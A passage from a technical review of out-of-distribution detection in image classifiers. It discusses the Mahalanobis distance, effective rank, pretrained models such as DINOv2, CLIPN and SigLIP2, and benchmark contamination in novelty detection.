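The results also contradict the idea that the network loses all information about the domain. For a classifier of kidney tissue, the false-positive rate on new domains was 76.6% with the softmax probability but 3.8% with the Mahalanobis distance. By the data-processing inequality, the Mahalanobis distance could not have separated the domains so well if the network's features carried no information about them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the mutual information, and that a detector may make poor use of the information in a network.

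The group's next paper, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), gives a more convincing explanation, based on how strongly a network responds to each direction. It considers a linear network trained with weight decay on two classes that differ along one direction. If the noise in the other directions averages zero and is independent of the noise along the class direction, responding to it only increases the loss. The best network therefore ignores the other directions, and its features stay the same in a new domain that differs only in those directions. Unlike the minimality argument, this explanation covers inputs that never occurred in training.

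To see whether trained networks behave this way, they measured the effective rank, which roughly counts the directions in which the features vary. In six of eight collections, it was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The exceptions were rocks and garbage, whose pictures vary widely within each class. But a weak domain signal remained. In 38 of 40 runs with ordinary training, pictures from new domains had larger components outside the main class directions than familiar pictures did.

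One remedy is to make the network also predict the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the training classes. On average, this reduced the Mahalanobis detector's false-positive rate from 25.6% to 13.9% on new domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% on new categories.

### Pretrained networks

DINOv2's low false-positive rate on new domains suggests that training on varied pictures preserves features that wouldn't help with a narrow task. Further training on one domain can undo much of this benefit. With the Mahalanobis distance, the average false-positive rate on new domains was 1.1% for the original DINOv2 and 22.3% after further training to classify the pictures in each collection.

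Varied training helps more with some kinds of novelty than with others. The original DINOv2 was worse than the ResNet-50 at detecting new categories within a domain. CLIPN did well on cars and food, whose names appear in the captions it learned from, but its AUROC on facial expressions ranged from 44.2% to 58.7% across three scores. Yang and colleagues found that pictures with "angry" in the caption often showed no human face. They note that the label-blindness theorem does not cover this kind of pretraining, because the captions act as labels.

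Pretraining also makes the tests harder to interpret. *ICONIC-444* (2026) warns that a pretrained network may already have been trained on pictures like the supposedly novel ones, which would inflate its score. Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays for this reason, expecting that DINOv2 had not been trained on such pictures, and it separated them from colon slides with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An error in a test can also lower the score. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 32.6% on a collection of documents. The network had been trained on the "novel" category, memos, so the detector correctly treated memos as familiar.

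### Evidence that detectors do not use

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that even a good classifier may be unable to detect novel inputs. They trained a network with labels to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training task didn't require learning what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so the features of the two overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%.

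Li and colleagues estimated how much evidence of novelty remains in the features of ImageNet classifiers by training a linear classifier on those features, using both familiar and novel pictures. Even with novel examples in its training data, the classifier could not clearly separate the harder collections of novel pictures from the familiar ones. They treat the remaining error as a limit on every detector that uses those features. But a nonlinear detector might do better, because a linear classifier can miss some of the information in the features, just as it cannot determine from two coin tosses whether the coins match.

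They also found that detectors fail to use evidence present in the features. They chose the directions in feature space that best separated familiar pictures from one novel collection, and calculated the Mahalanobis distance using only those directions. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, directions chosen for one novel collection could make detection worse on another, so a designer who doesn't know which novel inputs to expect can't choose the right directions in advance.

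*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) shows how much knowing the novel categories can matter. It collects 655 pictures from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of the 1,000 categories. No combination of eight networks and 21 detectors achieved a false-positive rate below 51%, and neither did eight models that match pictures with text. But when one of those eight models, SigLIP2, was given the names of the novel categories to compare with the familiar ones, the rate fell to 6.0%. The detector had lacked only the names, since SigLIP2's features already contained the evidence. However, no such list can include a disease that doesn't exist yet, Yang and colleagues' example of a category that every current dataset must lack.
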